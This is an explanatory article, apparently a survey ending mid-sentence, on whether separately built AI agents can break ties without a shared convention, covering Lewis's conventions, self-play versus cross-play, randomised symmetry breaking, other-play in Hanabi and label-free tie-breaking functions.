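# Can AI agents from different developers coordinate without a shared convention for breaking ties?

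## What is a tie, and what do separately built agents lack when they meet one?

In a coordination problem, several agents do well only if their choices fit together, and more than one combination of choices fits. Two robots rolling towards each other down a corridor face this problem. They pass safely if both swerve to their own right or both swerve to their own left, but they collide if one swerves right and the other left. Nothing about the corridor favours right over left. A company that builds both robots can program either rule into both. If two companies build one robot each without consulting each other, the robots may still collide because their rules differ, even if either rule would work if both robots followed it.

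AI agents now meet in this way outside the laboratory. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) cites self-driving cars from rival firms on the same roads, and coding software such as Cursor, where agents running on different companies' large language models (LLMs) work on the same program.

### Ties, labels and conventions

The corridor contains a tie, meaning two or more equally good joint plans that nothing in the task's payoffs or structure distinguishes. The stag hunt, an example from Rousseau, is a coordination problem without a tie. Two hunters get 2 each if both go after the stag and 1 each if both settle for hares, while a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. The hunters may not trust each other enough to try for the stag, but they can tell the two plans apart because one gives them both more.

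A label is a name, number, position or order that is attached to an option or an agent but is not part of the payoffs. "Right" is a label, and so is the serial number on a robot's chassis. A symmetry is a relabelling of options, observations or agents that leaves the task unchanged. For example, swapping left and right in the corridor doesn't change which passes are safe and which end in a crash. If a symmetry turns one best plan into another, a description of the task without labels cannot single out either plan.

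People settle many ties by convention, following one of several equally good rules because others follow it too. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account in a 1969 book, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still treats it as arguably the received view. On Lewis's definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, a regularity in how a group behaves in some recurring situation is a convention when everyone follows it, everyone expects everyone else to follow it, everyone ranks the possible outcomes in roughly the same way, and everyone wants the rest to conform so long as nearly all do. The choice of regularity must also be arbitrary, in that there is an incompatible alternative that everyone would want the rest to follow if nearly all followed that one instead. All of this has to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone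 knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Driving on the right in the United States meets this definition, and so does shaking hands where other groups bow.

By Lewis's conditions, agents from different developers lack any reason to expect each other to follow the same rule, because they share no population and no history. This is true even if each agent follows its own rule without fail. An agent can also follow its rule without suspecting that the rule is arbitrary. The philosopher Tyler Burge objected to Lewis in 1975 that people can keep to a convention without knowing of any alternative, and imagined an isolated society whose members believe their language is the only possible one. An agent that has only practised with its own copies is in much the same position.

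### Matching tasks and diverging tasks

In a matching task, agents succeed by choosing the same option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who want to have dinner together, like two restaurants equally well, and have not settled on one. In a diverging task, agents succeed by choosing different options or roles. Its everyday example is a dropped phone call: if both people ring back, both get a busy signal, and if both wait, nobody rings. (Each would also rather the other paid for the call, so a small conflict of interest sits on top of the tie.)

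Hayler and colleagues use a cleaner diverging task, the narrow tunnel. Two agents start at opposite ends of a row of five tiles and have to swap places, but the middle tile holds only one agent at a time. On every turn, both choose simultaneously whether to move left, move right or stay put, and the pair loses one point per turn until they have swapped. If both try to enter the middle tile, or both wait, neither makes progress. One has to go first, and the task gives no reason to pick either agent over the other. They modelled the tunnel on a 2024 video in which two Waymo robotaxis hesitate at a narrow passage, each trying to yield to the other. Such caution works well with human drivers, who go ahead when a car yields, but two equally cautious cars can block each other.

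Those two cars came from one company, but *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) reports that in October 2026 pedestrians filmed cars from three developers, a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab, in a standoff. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面* (2026), places the scene on a narrow street in Austin with parked cars on both sides. The person filming said the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab backed up to make room, moved forward, and backed up again. The short clip shows that the cars failed to settle which should go first, but it can't establish that this was a true tie, because one car may have had more space behind it than the others.

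Whether two agents face a matching task or a diverging task can depend solely on how one describes their options. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) uses a coin to show that a game in which two players must name the same side is equivalent to one in which they must name different sides, provided the names "heads" and "tails" don't influence their choices. The same is true in the corridor. The robots have a matching task if the options are each robot's own left and right, since both must go left or both right, but a diverging task if the options are the north and south walls, since one must go to each. "Keep right" works because two identical robots can both follow it and end up on different sides.

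When two agents each choose among five options, five of the twenty-five possible combinations match and twenty differ, so agents that must diverge are much more likely to succeed by luck than agents that must match. Agents that must match, as in the dinner example, need a common name for one of the options, and being alike helps them. In the tunnel, where they must diverge, being alike hurts, because a rule such as "wait", given to both, leaves both waiting. They need something that tells them apart. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports that identical LLM agents that acted only on what they could all see picked the same target when their job was to divide the targets up. In the cooking game Overcooked, they all picked the same station, so nobody prepared the input it needed.

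### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a small matching task that much of the later literature uses. Two strangers each pull one of the same ten levers, without talking. If they pull different levers, they get no reward. If they pull the same lever, they get its reward, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

"Pull a lever that pays 1" sounds like the obvious thing to do. As a joint plan it is incomplete, because it fits nine levers and the pair needs one. Two strangers who each follow it, choosing at random among the nine, match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. They could do better with a label, say by taking the leftmost of the nine. That works only if both see the levers in the same order, and only if the partner also goes for the leftmost and not the rightmost. A tie-breaking rule, meaning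 a rule that picks one of the tied plans, does its job only if all the agents apply the same one, and where there is one such rule there are usually several. The tie then returns one level up, as a tie between rules. (The 0.9 lever has no twin, which is why other-play, the training method that Hu and colleagues propose, settles on it.)

### Why practice with copies misleads

The usual way to train a team of cooperating agents is self-play, which means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. In the lever game, a self-play learner tries levers until both copies pull the same one. The reward reinforces that choice, and soon the copies pull, say, the fourth lever every time and get the full reward of 1. Another run of the same program may end on the seventh. Cross-play exposes this difference by putting together agents that were trained or built separately. *A New Formalism, Method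 and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) observes that in the corridor, the side a robot learns to swerve to in self-play would be random, so robots from separate training runs would crash half the time.

Hu and colleagues measured the gap in a richer task, the cooperative card game Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must share information through a limited supply of hints. The maximum score is 25. They trained twelve agents by one method, varying only the network design and the random seed. The agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with copies of themselves, but only 2.52 when playing with one another. For example, one agent would hint a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner would read the hint as "play your second card".

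The four training methods that Hu and colleagues compared all scored between 23.93 and 24.09 in self-play, but their cross-play averages ranged from 2.52 to 22.07. Self-play scores would therefore have been no help in choosing between them. All these agents came from one laboratory and largely one body of code. They were also small networks that learned the game from nothing, so the figures do not carry over to language models, which are trained on a great deal of common human text. The reasoning still applies, because a developer that tests an agent only against its own copies measures how well it keeps to its own conventions and learns little about how it will do with a partner that has different ones.

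The terms "self-play" and "cross-play" need some adjusting for language models, since a model usually gets no training on the particular task and only reads a description of it. Hayler and colleagues count two instances of one model, with the same prompt and different roles, as self-play, reasoning that providers may tune their models to work well with their own copies. When the model writes a program that plays every role, self-play means running that program's parts together. Cross-play then pairs parts of separately written programs, which may come from two companies' models or from the same model asked twice.

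### The standard formal model

Researchers model such tasks as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It has a set of agents, a set of world states and, for each agent, a set of actions and a set of private observations. It also has a starting distribution over states and a time limit. When the agents take the joint action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the whole team receives a single reward R(s, a). Further probabilities determine what each agent observes. At each step, every agent receives its own observation and acts using only its own history of actions and observations. A policy is a rule that turns such histories into actions, and J(π¹, π²) is the expected total reward when the first agent follows π¹ and the second follows π². The lever game is about the smallest possible case, with one state, one step and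 nothing to observe. Because the agents share the reward, none gains from another's loss, and any failure is a failure to coordinate.

Self-play searches for the pair of policies with the highest J. Hayler and colleagues define the cross-play score of developers i and j as the average of J(π¹ᵢ, π²ⱼ) and J(π¹ⱼ, π²ᵢ), so that each developer's agent plays each position once.

Formally, a symmetry is a one-to-one relabelling φ of states, actions and observations for which P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a) always holds, and which likewise preserves the rewards and observation probabilities. Hu and colleagues left out relabellings that swap the agents, but Treutlein and colleagues included them. They are needed for the narrow tunnel, because reflecting the tunnel swaps the left and right agents. Treutlein and colleagues also define when two Dec-POMDPs are the same problem under different labels,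 which is a reasonable model of two developers' simulators in which lever 3 in one is lever 7 in the other.

### What developers may have in common

Few real agents meet with nothing in common except the payoffs. What they may or may not share includes:

- The payoffs and rules of the task. Without these the agents do not face one problem at all. Two carmakers that weigh a minute's delay against a scraped mirror differently may already disagree about which plans are best.
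- The text that describes the task. An LLM agent reads words, and the words carry hints that the payoffs do not.
- A human language. Alphabetical order looks like a neutral way to break a tie, but as Hayler and colleagues point out, "cat" comes before "dog" while *Hund* comes before *Katze*. Two agents reading the same website in English and in German would apply one rule and make opposite choices.
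- Overlapping training data. Ballestero and colleagues note that many agents rest on models trained on similar text, and some on the very same model. In the experiments of *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), drawing the players from one model family improved coordination. Training can also pull agents apart. For *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), researchers tuned one copy of GPT-3.5, by now a very old model, on American driving rules and another on Indian ones, then had an emergency vehicle come up behind them. The pair failed to coordinate in 31 of 40 runs, often because they conflicted over which side to yield to. The researchers offer this as an illustration and not as an estimate of how often such failures occur.
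- Names for the options, such as "heads" and "tails", or numbers on the levers.
- Player numbers or roles. "Player 1 goes first" would settle the tunnel at once, provided somebody outside the pair hands out the numbers. Two cars nose to nose have none, and each may count itself as number one.
- A clock, or some other event that both can observe. Traffic signals work this way: drivers tie what they do to a colour they can all see.
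- A message channel. According to 凤凰网, the three firms' cars in Austin had none between them. Even with a channel, two proposals can cross, and the messages need a meaning that both sides already share.

It also matters whether the agents know what they share. Ballestero and colleagues assume that both players see the same names for the options and that both know this. A number painted on a lever is much less useful to an agent that cannot tell whether its partner also sees it.

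Finally, developers can agree on a method without agreeing on a plan. Hu and colleagues ask what general learning rule separate designers should all adopt if their agents will later meet in tasks that nobody can foresee. They call the resulting problem zero-shot coordination, which means coordinating at the first meeting with a separately trained partner that was also built to coordinate with strangers.

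Whether agents from different developers can break ties depends on which of these things they have. The next sections start with agents that have no common labels, then add names, common text, experience of a partner and messages.

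## What can agents with no labels achieve in principle?

Suppose two agents from different developers face a tie and share only the task's payoffs and rules, so neither can use names or order to choose. This case is extreme, but economists and computer scientists know exactly how well such agents can do, which provides a baseline for measuring how much names, training or messages help.

### One meeting

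A rule that doesn't use labels must choose lever 3 and lever 7 with equal probability, because swapping their numbers changes nothing the rule can use. The same holds for every pair of levers, so each of the ten has probability 1/10. With n options, each has probability 1/n. Ballestero and colleagues state as a proposition that uniform random choice is the only behaviour that depends neither on the names of the options nor on which player is which.

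Whatever option one agent picks, the other picks the same one with probability 1/n. So two such agents succeed with probability 1/n in a matching task and (n−1)/n in a diverging task. With ten levers, these rates are 10% and 90%. With two options, as in the corridor, both are 50%.

An agent that chooses uniformly gets these rates whatever its partner does. If the partner always pulls the fourth lever, a uniform chooser will pull the same lever one time in ten. Ballestero and colleagues also prove that no agent can guarantee itself more, since the partner might also be choosing uniformly, in which case every choice matches with probability 1/n. A developer that knows nothing about the other company's agent can therefore guarantee these rates on its own. They may be enough for some diverging tasks. Two delivery robots that pick at random among fifty equally good charging bays will clash only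 2% of the time, though they would also succeed only 2% of the time if they had to meet at one.

Suppose two agents share names for the options and follow the same policy, choosing option i with probability pᵢ. They pick the same option with probability p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ². This sum is smallest, at 1/n, when all the probabilities are equal, and it reaches 1 when the agents always choose one particular option. Shared names can therefore raise success in a matching task from 1/n to certainty. In a diverging task they don't help these agents, because uniform choice already gives the best rate they can reach and any common preference for one name makes them clash more often.

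A difference between the agents helps them diverge. If one picks option i with probability pᵢ and the other with probability qᵢ, they pick the same option with probability p₁q₁ + … + pₙqₙ, which is zero when no option has a positive probability for both. Agents from two companies may therefore be better at picking different options than two copies of one agent, because the companies made different choices in building them. Neither company can count on this, though, and the same difference makes it harder for the agents to match when they have to.

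Random play in diverging tasks can also become unstable when developers keep adjusting their agents. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams* (2022) studies teams whose members all follow the same strategy. It proves, for a broad class of games, that when the members have found a locally best common strategy, they can still improve by moving in different directions if and only if at least one of them is randomising. In the narrow tunnel, for example, suppose each agent enters with probability 0.5, so that exactly one enters half the time. Neither can gain by changing alone, because every choice succeeds half the time against a partner that enters with probability 0.5. But if one agent goes up to 0.6 and the other down to 0.4, the probability that exactly one enters rises to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If both go up to 0.6, it falls to 0.48. Two companies that each retune their own agent without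 consulting the other could produce either result, and the paper warns that this kind of instability, if handled carelessly, might lead to major coordination failures.

### Why identical agents need randomness

So far the agents could toss coins. Many programs are deterministic, meaning they use no randomness, and a diverging task can be impossible for copies of such a program. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, trace this result to Dana Angluin, who proved in 1980 that anonymous processors cannot break a symmetry deterministically. To see why, suppose two copies of one program start at opposite ends of the tunnel and run in step. A deterministic program is a fixed rule that turns the current state and the latest input into an action, a message and a next state.

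1. Both copies start in the same state. The tunnel looks the same from either end, so they also receive the same input.
2. The same rule, applied to the same state and input, produces the same action, the same message and the same next state in both.
3. Each copy now receives the other's message. The two messages are identical and so is everything else the copies observe, so their inputs are the same again.
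4. Step 2 therefore applies to the next round, and to every round after it.

The copies always do the same thing, however long they run. A cleverer program would not help, because the argument holds for any rule. Talking does not help either, because an agent that sends "you go first" receives "you go first" at the same moment. In a matching task with shared names, acting identically guarantees success.

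The two Waymo robotaxis at the narrow passage came close to this situation. They can't have been in exactly the same state, since real cars arrive at different moments and see the road from different angles. Such a difference breaks the tie only if it leads the software to send one car forward and hold the other back.

Angluin's argument is about copies of the same program, so it doesn't strictly apply to agents from different developers. But it still holds if their programs behave alike in the situation at hand, even if they share no code. For example, if two companies independently program their cars to wait three seconds and then go, the cars will block each other. If one company had happened to choose four seconds, the cars would have passed.

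The copies can use randomness to escape the loop. Each agent tosses its own coin every round and enters the tunnel on heads. Half the time the tosses differ, so one agent enters and the other stays put. From then on the agents are in different states, so the argument no longer holds, and an ordinary deterministic program can finish the job. The chance that they are still stuck after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. The two developers only have to make their agents toss a coin when stuck; the agents need no messages or common names.

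### Random numbers as temporary names

Choosing at random until the agents' choices no longer conflict is slow, and on a road it may be dangerous. If the agents can send messages, they can compare random numbers before moving. Patil and colleagues analyse this in the XOR game, where two agents each choose one of two actions and score only if their actions differ. In the general version, n agents have n actions and must all choose different ones.

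They call agents homogeneous if the same input and the same random bits would always lead them to the same output. Each agent draws a string of k random bits and broadcasts it. If two agents draw the same string, nothing distinguishes them, so they act alike and the team fails. If all the strings differ, every agent can sort the list, and the agent with the highest number takes the first action, the next agent the second, and so on. The theorem of Patil and colleagues is that homogeneous agents who share k bits each can do no better than this. Their best chance of solving the game equals the chance that all n strings differ, which is

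(1 − 1/2ᵏ) × (1 − 2/2ᵏ) × … × (1 − (n−1)/2ᵏ).

Two agents that each draw one random bit have a one-half chance of drawing the same value. More bits quickly reduce that chance. Ten agents that draw 16-bit numbers have 65,536 values to draw from. They form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/65,536, so the chance of any collision is about 45/65,536, or 0.07%. If a collision happens, the agents can draw again.

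Patil and colleagues also built this procedure into a neural network that all the agents share. At every step, each agent draws a number between 0 and 1, which the others can see, and ignores every agent with a lower number. The agent with the highest number therefore considers only the task, while the one with the lowest also considers every other agent. This method succeeded every time in the two-agent XOR game. Six standard training methods without such a ranking never succeeded when each agent deterministically took the action it rated most probable. When the agents instead sampled from their learned probabilities, they succeeded half the time, the same rate as if each had flipped a coin. With three agents and three actions, the new method again had a success rate of 1.0, while the standard methods reached 0.22 by sampling, which is the rate for random guessing (3!/3³).

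When the researchers replaced the random ranking with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, the score fell to that of the standard methods. Noise alone was not enough because the agents have to compare their random draws with each other, and dropout gives them nothing to compare. An existing method in which the agents decide one after another in a fixed order did as well as the random ranking. But someone has to supply that order, and Patil and colleagues observe that agreeing on who decides first is the same problem the agents were supposed to solve.

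Agents may fail to learn a solution even when one exists. A network trained with two agents and three actions failed completely when a third agent joined. With five agents and five actions, choosing actions at random succeeds only 3.8% of the time (5!/5⁵), and training never converged, even after the researchers added intermediate rewards. But agents often don't need the ranking. In a task where they collected food that kept reappearing at random places, agents without the ranking did about as well because their different positions already distinguished them. Relying on such differences can fail when the scenario changes. In a simplified version of the StarCraft combat game, agents without the ranking won every battle of the kind they had trained on but none in a larger scenario, while agents with the ranking won 83% and 50%, respectively.

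Sorting is the weak point for agents from different developers, because "the higher number goes first" is itself a convention, and "the lower number goes first" would work equally well. The proof assumes that all the agents sort the same way, which they do because they are alike. Suppose company A's agent lets the higher number go first and company B's lets the lower one go first. Both go when A's agent draws the higher number, and both wait when B's agent draws it. They fail on every draw, whereas two agents that tossed coins would have succeeded half the time. Published standards that use random tie-breakers avoid this by specifying which number goes first. Without a standard, the two agents must also settle on either "higher first" or "lower first", which they can do by trial and error if they meet often enough.

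### A second try

*Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990) works out the best way to play when the same partners face the same tie repeatedly, have identical preferences, and can communicate only through their choices. Players may use only "attainable" strategies. *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (Goyal and Janssen, 1996) explains that in such a strategy, a player treats alike all the options that nothing yet distinguishes, and players in like positions follow the same plan. Each round can create new distinctions. After one round of the lever game, both players can refer to "the lever I pulled" and "the lever you pulled", and they need no common numbering to match these descriptions because one player's "I" is the other's "you". Haller and Crawford show how players can use such precedents as focal points, which are options that stand out for reasons outside the payoffs.

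With two options, the first round succeeds with probability 1/2. After a mismatch, each player can stay with its own option or switch to its partner's. If both stay or both switch, they mismatch again. Since both follow the same plan, the best they can do is toss a fair coin to decide whether to stay or switch. Every round then succeeds with probability 1/2, so the first match takes 2 rounds on average, with no upper limit on the number of rounds.

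With three options, the players match in the first round only one time in three. But a mismatch leaves exactly one option that neither player chose. Both can identify it as the only such option, so both choose it in round two and are certain to match. They need 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3 rounds on average, and never more than two. The third option makes the task easier for players who get a second try, even though it makes matching in a single round harder.

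With four options, a mismatch leaves two untouched options, and the players again have no way to single one out. They can choose at random between those two or between the two they have already tried, and either way they need 2.5 rounds on average. With five options, a mismatch leaves three untouched, and the players can continue as in the three-option case. This takes 7/3 rounds on average and never more than three. An odd number of options helps because each mismatch uses up two, which can eventually leave a single untouched option for both players to choose.

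All this depends on seeing what the partner did. In *Learning from Failure*, Blume and Franco (2002) study the harder case of an organisation whose members cannot fully observe one another's actions. Some unknown combinations of actions succeed, and the members keep trying until they find one. They prove that a best attainable strategy exists here too, for any number of rounds. Suppose the players in the three-lever example learn only that the first round failed. Each knows which lever it pulled, but cannot tell its partner's lever from the untouched one. If each player repeats its own lever with probability x and splits the rest evenly between the other two, the chance of a match in round two is (1−x)(1+3x)/4. This is highest at x = 1/3, where it equals 1/3, the same chance as in round one. If they had seen each other's levers, they would have been certain to succeed. A developer who wants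 its agent to settle ties with strangers therefore has good reason to make the agent's choices easy to observe.

### A tie between learning rules

Once the players find a match, they have to keep it. Haller and Crawford note that with two options, they can either repeat the pair of actions that worked or alternate between it and the other matching pair. Goyal and Janssen object that because both plans are optimal, one player may repeat while the other alternates, so that they match only every second round. A two-stage version of the lever game contains the same tie. More experience does not settle which rule the other player is following, because any finite run of successes fits infinitely many rules, such as "repeat ten times, then switch".

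Goyal and Janssen distinguish a player doing its part in some best joint plan from both players doing their parts in the same one. Goodwill and intelligence on each side guarantee only the first. The two are equivalent when there is exactly one best plan, as in the game with three unlabelled options. Once the players have matched on one option, the remaining two look alike to them, so neither player could expect the other to switch to a particular one, and repeating is the only sure way to keep matching. There are several best plans with two options, four, or six or more, and in Goyal and Janssen's view the players need a higher-level convention to choose among them. Rational learning can explain how one convention grows out of another, but it has to start from some convention.

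Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who watch each other and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule will eventually predict each other correctly, provided that their initial beliefs do not rule out what the other actually does. Goyal and Janssen argue that this condition already serves the same purpose as a convention. In their example, one player always plays R. The other gives some probability to "R once, then L for ever", some to "R twice, then L for ever", and so on, but none to "always R". Every round it expects the switch to L to come now, and every round it is wrong. The two never coordinate, even though the learner updates its beliefs correctly. There are uncountably many possible strategies, and a player can give positive probability to only countably many of them, so it needs some idea in advance of what a partner is likely to do.

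One reply to this objection is that players can prefer the simplest of the best plans, and "repeat what worked" looks simpler than any rule with switches in it. Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012) take this approach in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*. They show that when players are patient, having to use the same strategy hardly limits the payoffs they can reach, which makes sense because a few wasted rounds at the start matter little in a long relationship. They then identify focal strategies by requiring both efficiency and simplicity, and report experiments that support many aspects of the theory.

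Simplicity gives separately built agents some reason to expect each other to repeat what worked before, but it does not determine what counts as repeating. Goyal and Janssen illustrate this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Two people describe the same options in vocabularies that diverge after a certain date, so each believes that they have kept to their choice and that the other has changed. The same problem can arise when two robots meet in a corridor. Suppose each keeps to its own right the first time they pass, which puts the westbound robot on the north side. Later they meet again with their directions reversed. One developer's robot has recorded "keep to my right" and the other's has recorded "keep to the wall I used last time", so they choose the same side and collide. Two copies of one program would have recorded the first meeting in the same terms.

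### Do people find the best rule?

Having only one best plan avoids the problem that Goyal and Janssen found with having several, but human players may still fail to use it. Andreas Blume and Uri Gneezy's *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* (2000) tested this in the laboratory with people who played coordination games repeatedly. It found evidence of optimal learning when the task made few mental demands and players received limited information. Irrelevant information and a more complex task both got in the way.

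A later experiment helps explain why. Blume and Gneezy (2010), in *Cognitive forward induction and coordination without common knowledge*, gave students a disc with five equal sectors, two black and three white. One white sector lay between the two black ones, and the other two white sectors lay side by side. Two players each picked a sector, and each earned 20 shekels if they picked the same one. The experimenters flipped and turned the disc at random between the two choices, so the players could not rely on a description like "the black one on the left". Two players who both aim for black match half the time, because the black sectors are interchangeable, but they can match every time if both notice that the white sector between the black ones is unique.

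Of 30 students playing with a partner, 11 picked the enclosed sector in the first round, 12 picked black and 7 picked one of the other whites. Paired at random, those choices match about 23% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from blind guessing. When Blume and Gneezy had another 30 students play against themselves, choosing once and then again after a random flip, 17 picked the enclosed sector. Some people evidently never noticed it. The gap between 17 and 11 suggests that others noticed it but doubted that a partner would, in which case black is the sensible choice. A current language model might well spot the enclosed sector every time, but its developer would still need grounds to think that the other company's agent spots it too and expects the same of its partner.

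Blume and Gneezy gave players such grounds in another version of the game, where one player could take $6 for certain or play the disc game for $10. Aiming for black is worth only $5 on average, so turning down the $6 makes sense mainly for a player who has seen the better option and hopes the partner will too. Among partners who knew about this choice, 45 of 77 picked the enclosed sector, compared with 18 of 80 among those who did not know.

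## Does other-play let separately trained agents coordinate?

Blume and Gneezy's players did better when they had reason to expect their partners to reason as they did. AI developers could create such an expectation by all adopting the same learning rule, a procedure that takes in a task and returns a policy for every agent in it. Hu and colleagues have in mind carmakers whose vehicles meet in new traffic situations every day. They propose a rule called other-play, which rewards policies that still work when each agent's labels are shuffled according to the task's symmetries.

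### Training with a relabelled partner

Where self-play maximises the expected reward J(π¹, π²), other-play maximises

J_OP(π) = the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all symmetries φ of the task.

Here φ(π²) is the second agent's policy with its labels changed. If π² always pulls the fourth lever and φ swaps the fourth and seventh levers, then φ(π²) always pulls the seventh.

The formula relabels only one agent, although two developers who train separately would each have their own labels. It still gives the average score of two agents that follow the same plan, each under its own random labels. This is because a symmetry leaves the task unchanged, so relabelling both agents in the same way never changes their score, and applying one random symmetry after another gives a third random symmetry.

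In the ten-lever game, suppose an agent plans to always pull the fourth lever. After a random relabelling, its partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine levers that give a reward of 1, so the two match one time in nine and the expected reward is about 0.11. Choosing at random among the nine gives the same expected reward. Relabelling only swaps levers with equal rewards, so it never moves the one lever that gives 0.9. Both agents will find that lever under any labels, so pulling it earns 0.9. Hu and colleagues ran both training methods 30 times on this game. The self-play agents earned 1 with their own partners but failed with partners from other runs, while the other-play agents earned 0.9 with both.

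Other-play avoids the tie here rather than breaking it. If the tenth lever paid only 0.1, other-play agents would gamble on the other nine, because that would be worth slightly more. If all ten levers paid 1, they would match one time in ten, like any agents without shared labels for the levers. The method helps when a task offers a good option outside the tie. Treutlein and colleagues mention robots that can avoid a collision by slowing down as well as by swerving left or right. Slowing down has no mirror image, so robots trained with other-play would choose it as long as the delay was less bad than the risk of a crash.

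Hu and colleagues also argue that if one developer uses other-play, the other can do no better than to use it too. But other-play can be a poor response to a different method. Self-play agents never pull the 0.9 lever, so an other-play agent paired with one earns nothing, whereas an agent choosing at random among the other nine levers would match it one time in nine. The developers' choice of training method therefore resembles the stag hunt. Both can see that they would do better if they both used other-play, because two other-play agents earn 0.9 and two self-play agents average 0.11, but each has to trust the other to use it.

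### Hanabi, with other agents and with people

In Hanabi, swapping the colours of the cards leaves the game unchanged. The five colours give 5! = 120 such symmetries. At the start of every training game, Hu and colleagues shuffled the colours separately for each agent, so that one agent's blue might be its partner's red. A pair trained this way cannot learn that a blue hint in particular means "play your fifth card".

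They added this shuffling to an existing self-play method, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), and to a version of SAD in which the network also learns to predict whether each of its own cards is ready to play or safe to discard. This gave the four training methods whose self-play scores hardly differed. Their average scores, out of 25, were:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
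| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with card prediction and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play added nearly 13 points to the cross-play score of plain SAD. But card prediction alone, which has nothing to do with symmetry, added even more. Much of the original failure must therefore have had causes other than the colour labels. Hu and colleagues think card prediction encourages agents to act on what the hints actually reveal about the cards.

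One of these causes shows up in the agents that used other-play without card prediction. Those with the simplest networks played together almost perfectly, but those with larger networks found more varied strategies and coordinated less well. The worst partner used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't change this rule, because it treats every colour the same.

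To see whether other-play also helps with people, Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent, in random order and without being told anything about either. Two different people played each shuffled deck, one with each agent. People averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three.

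The self-play agent in this test had averaged 20.99 with agents from other runs of the same program. Its low score with people shows that an agent can coordinate across training runs and still do poorly with a quite different kind of partner. The test was small, and Hu and colleagues call its results preliminary.

### Plans that survive the shuffling

Hu and colleagues' argument that other-play is the best learning rule assumes that each task has just one best plan under other-play. Treutlein and colleagues showed that some tasks have several. To do so, they first had to define exactly what it means for developers to share no labels, which they did with the label-free coordination game:

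1. Each developer receives a copy of the same task, with the labels of its states, actions, observations and agents randomly shuffled.
2. Each runs a learning algorithm on its copy and obtains a joint plan for all the agents.
3. Each keeps one agent's part of its plan and discards the rest.
4. These parts, translated back into the original labels, play the task together, and every developer receives the team's score.

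The label-free coordination problem is to find the one algorithm that would earn the most if every developer used it.

Other-play fails to solve this problem in the two-stage lever game. Two agents choose between two levers, twice, and see each other's first choice before making the second. In each round, they earn 1 if they match and lose 1 if they don't. As in Haller and Crawford's two-option case, they match half the time in the first round, and a second round after a mismatch is again a coin toss, worth 0 on average. After a match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch to the other lever. Either plan is worth

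½ × (1 + 1) + ½ × (−1 + 0) = 0.5,

and no plan does better under other-play. If one agent repeats and the other switches, a match in the first round guarantees a mismatch in the second, and the pair averages

½ × (1 − 1) + ½ × (−1 + 0) = −0.5.

When half of all training runs end in "repeat" and half in "switch", half of the pairings between runs score 0.5 and half score −0.5. The average is 0, the same as agents would get by choosing at random in both rounds. Other-play cannot prevent this because it shuffles the lever labels once for the whole game, so agents can still choose "the lever we just pulled" or "the other lever" whatever the labels are.

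Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 pairs of agents with other-play. About 51% of the pairs learned one of the two plans and 49% the other, and the average cross-play score was −0.03. The two plans tie only when there are exactly two levers. With three or ten, only "repeat" guarantees another match.

Shuffling the levers again before the second round might remove the tie, but then "the lever we just pulled" would no longer mean anything, and the agents would have to choose at random in both rounds. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten allow such separate shuffles in their 1988 theory of how players choose between equilibria. Treutlein and colleagues point out that separate shuffles would force agents to choose at random even with ten levers, where repeating is the obvious thing to do. Such shuffles would also prevent players from learning what each other's messages mean. Treutlein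 and colleagues leave open whether some definition of symmetry between shuffling once and shuffling before each round would make tie-breaking unnecessary without preventing useful coordination.

In diverging tasks, separately trained agents can still learn incompatible plans. Hu and colleagues' version of other-play never swaps the agents, so in the narrow tunnel one developer's agents could learn "the left agent goes first" and another's "the right agent goes first". Treutlein and colleagues' version rules out both plans, but then the agents can only choose at random. In one of their examples, two agents each choose A or B. They earn 1 if they choose differently, lose 1/2 if both choose A and lose 1 if both choose B. A plan that assigns A to one agent and B to the other earns 1 in self-play, but averages only 1/8 if each developer's agent is equally likely to end up with either role. The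 best plan under other-play is for each agent to choose A with probability 4/7, which earns 1/7 on average.

### Adding a common tie-breaking rule

Treutlein and colleagues propose to fix other-play by adding a tie-breaking function, which gives every plan a score that does not depend on labels. Each developer trains several plans with other-play, scores them with the same function and keeps the one with the highest score. They prove that this solves the label-free coordination problem in every task if the function always ranks one plan above the others. A developer cannot gain by using another method if all the others use this one. In the two-stage lever game, everyone earns 0.5 with this method.

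A tie-breaking function can have a rationale. For example, it could favour plans in which the choices in the two rounds are more closely related, which would select "repeat". But developers need a function that also works in tasks they haven't thought of. For this, Treutlein and colleagues use a neural network with random weights that nobody ever trains. Everyone who starts from the same random seed gets the same network, which serves as a hash function, a fixed but arbitrary way of turning data into numbers. It scores a plan as follows:

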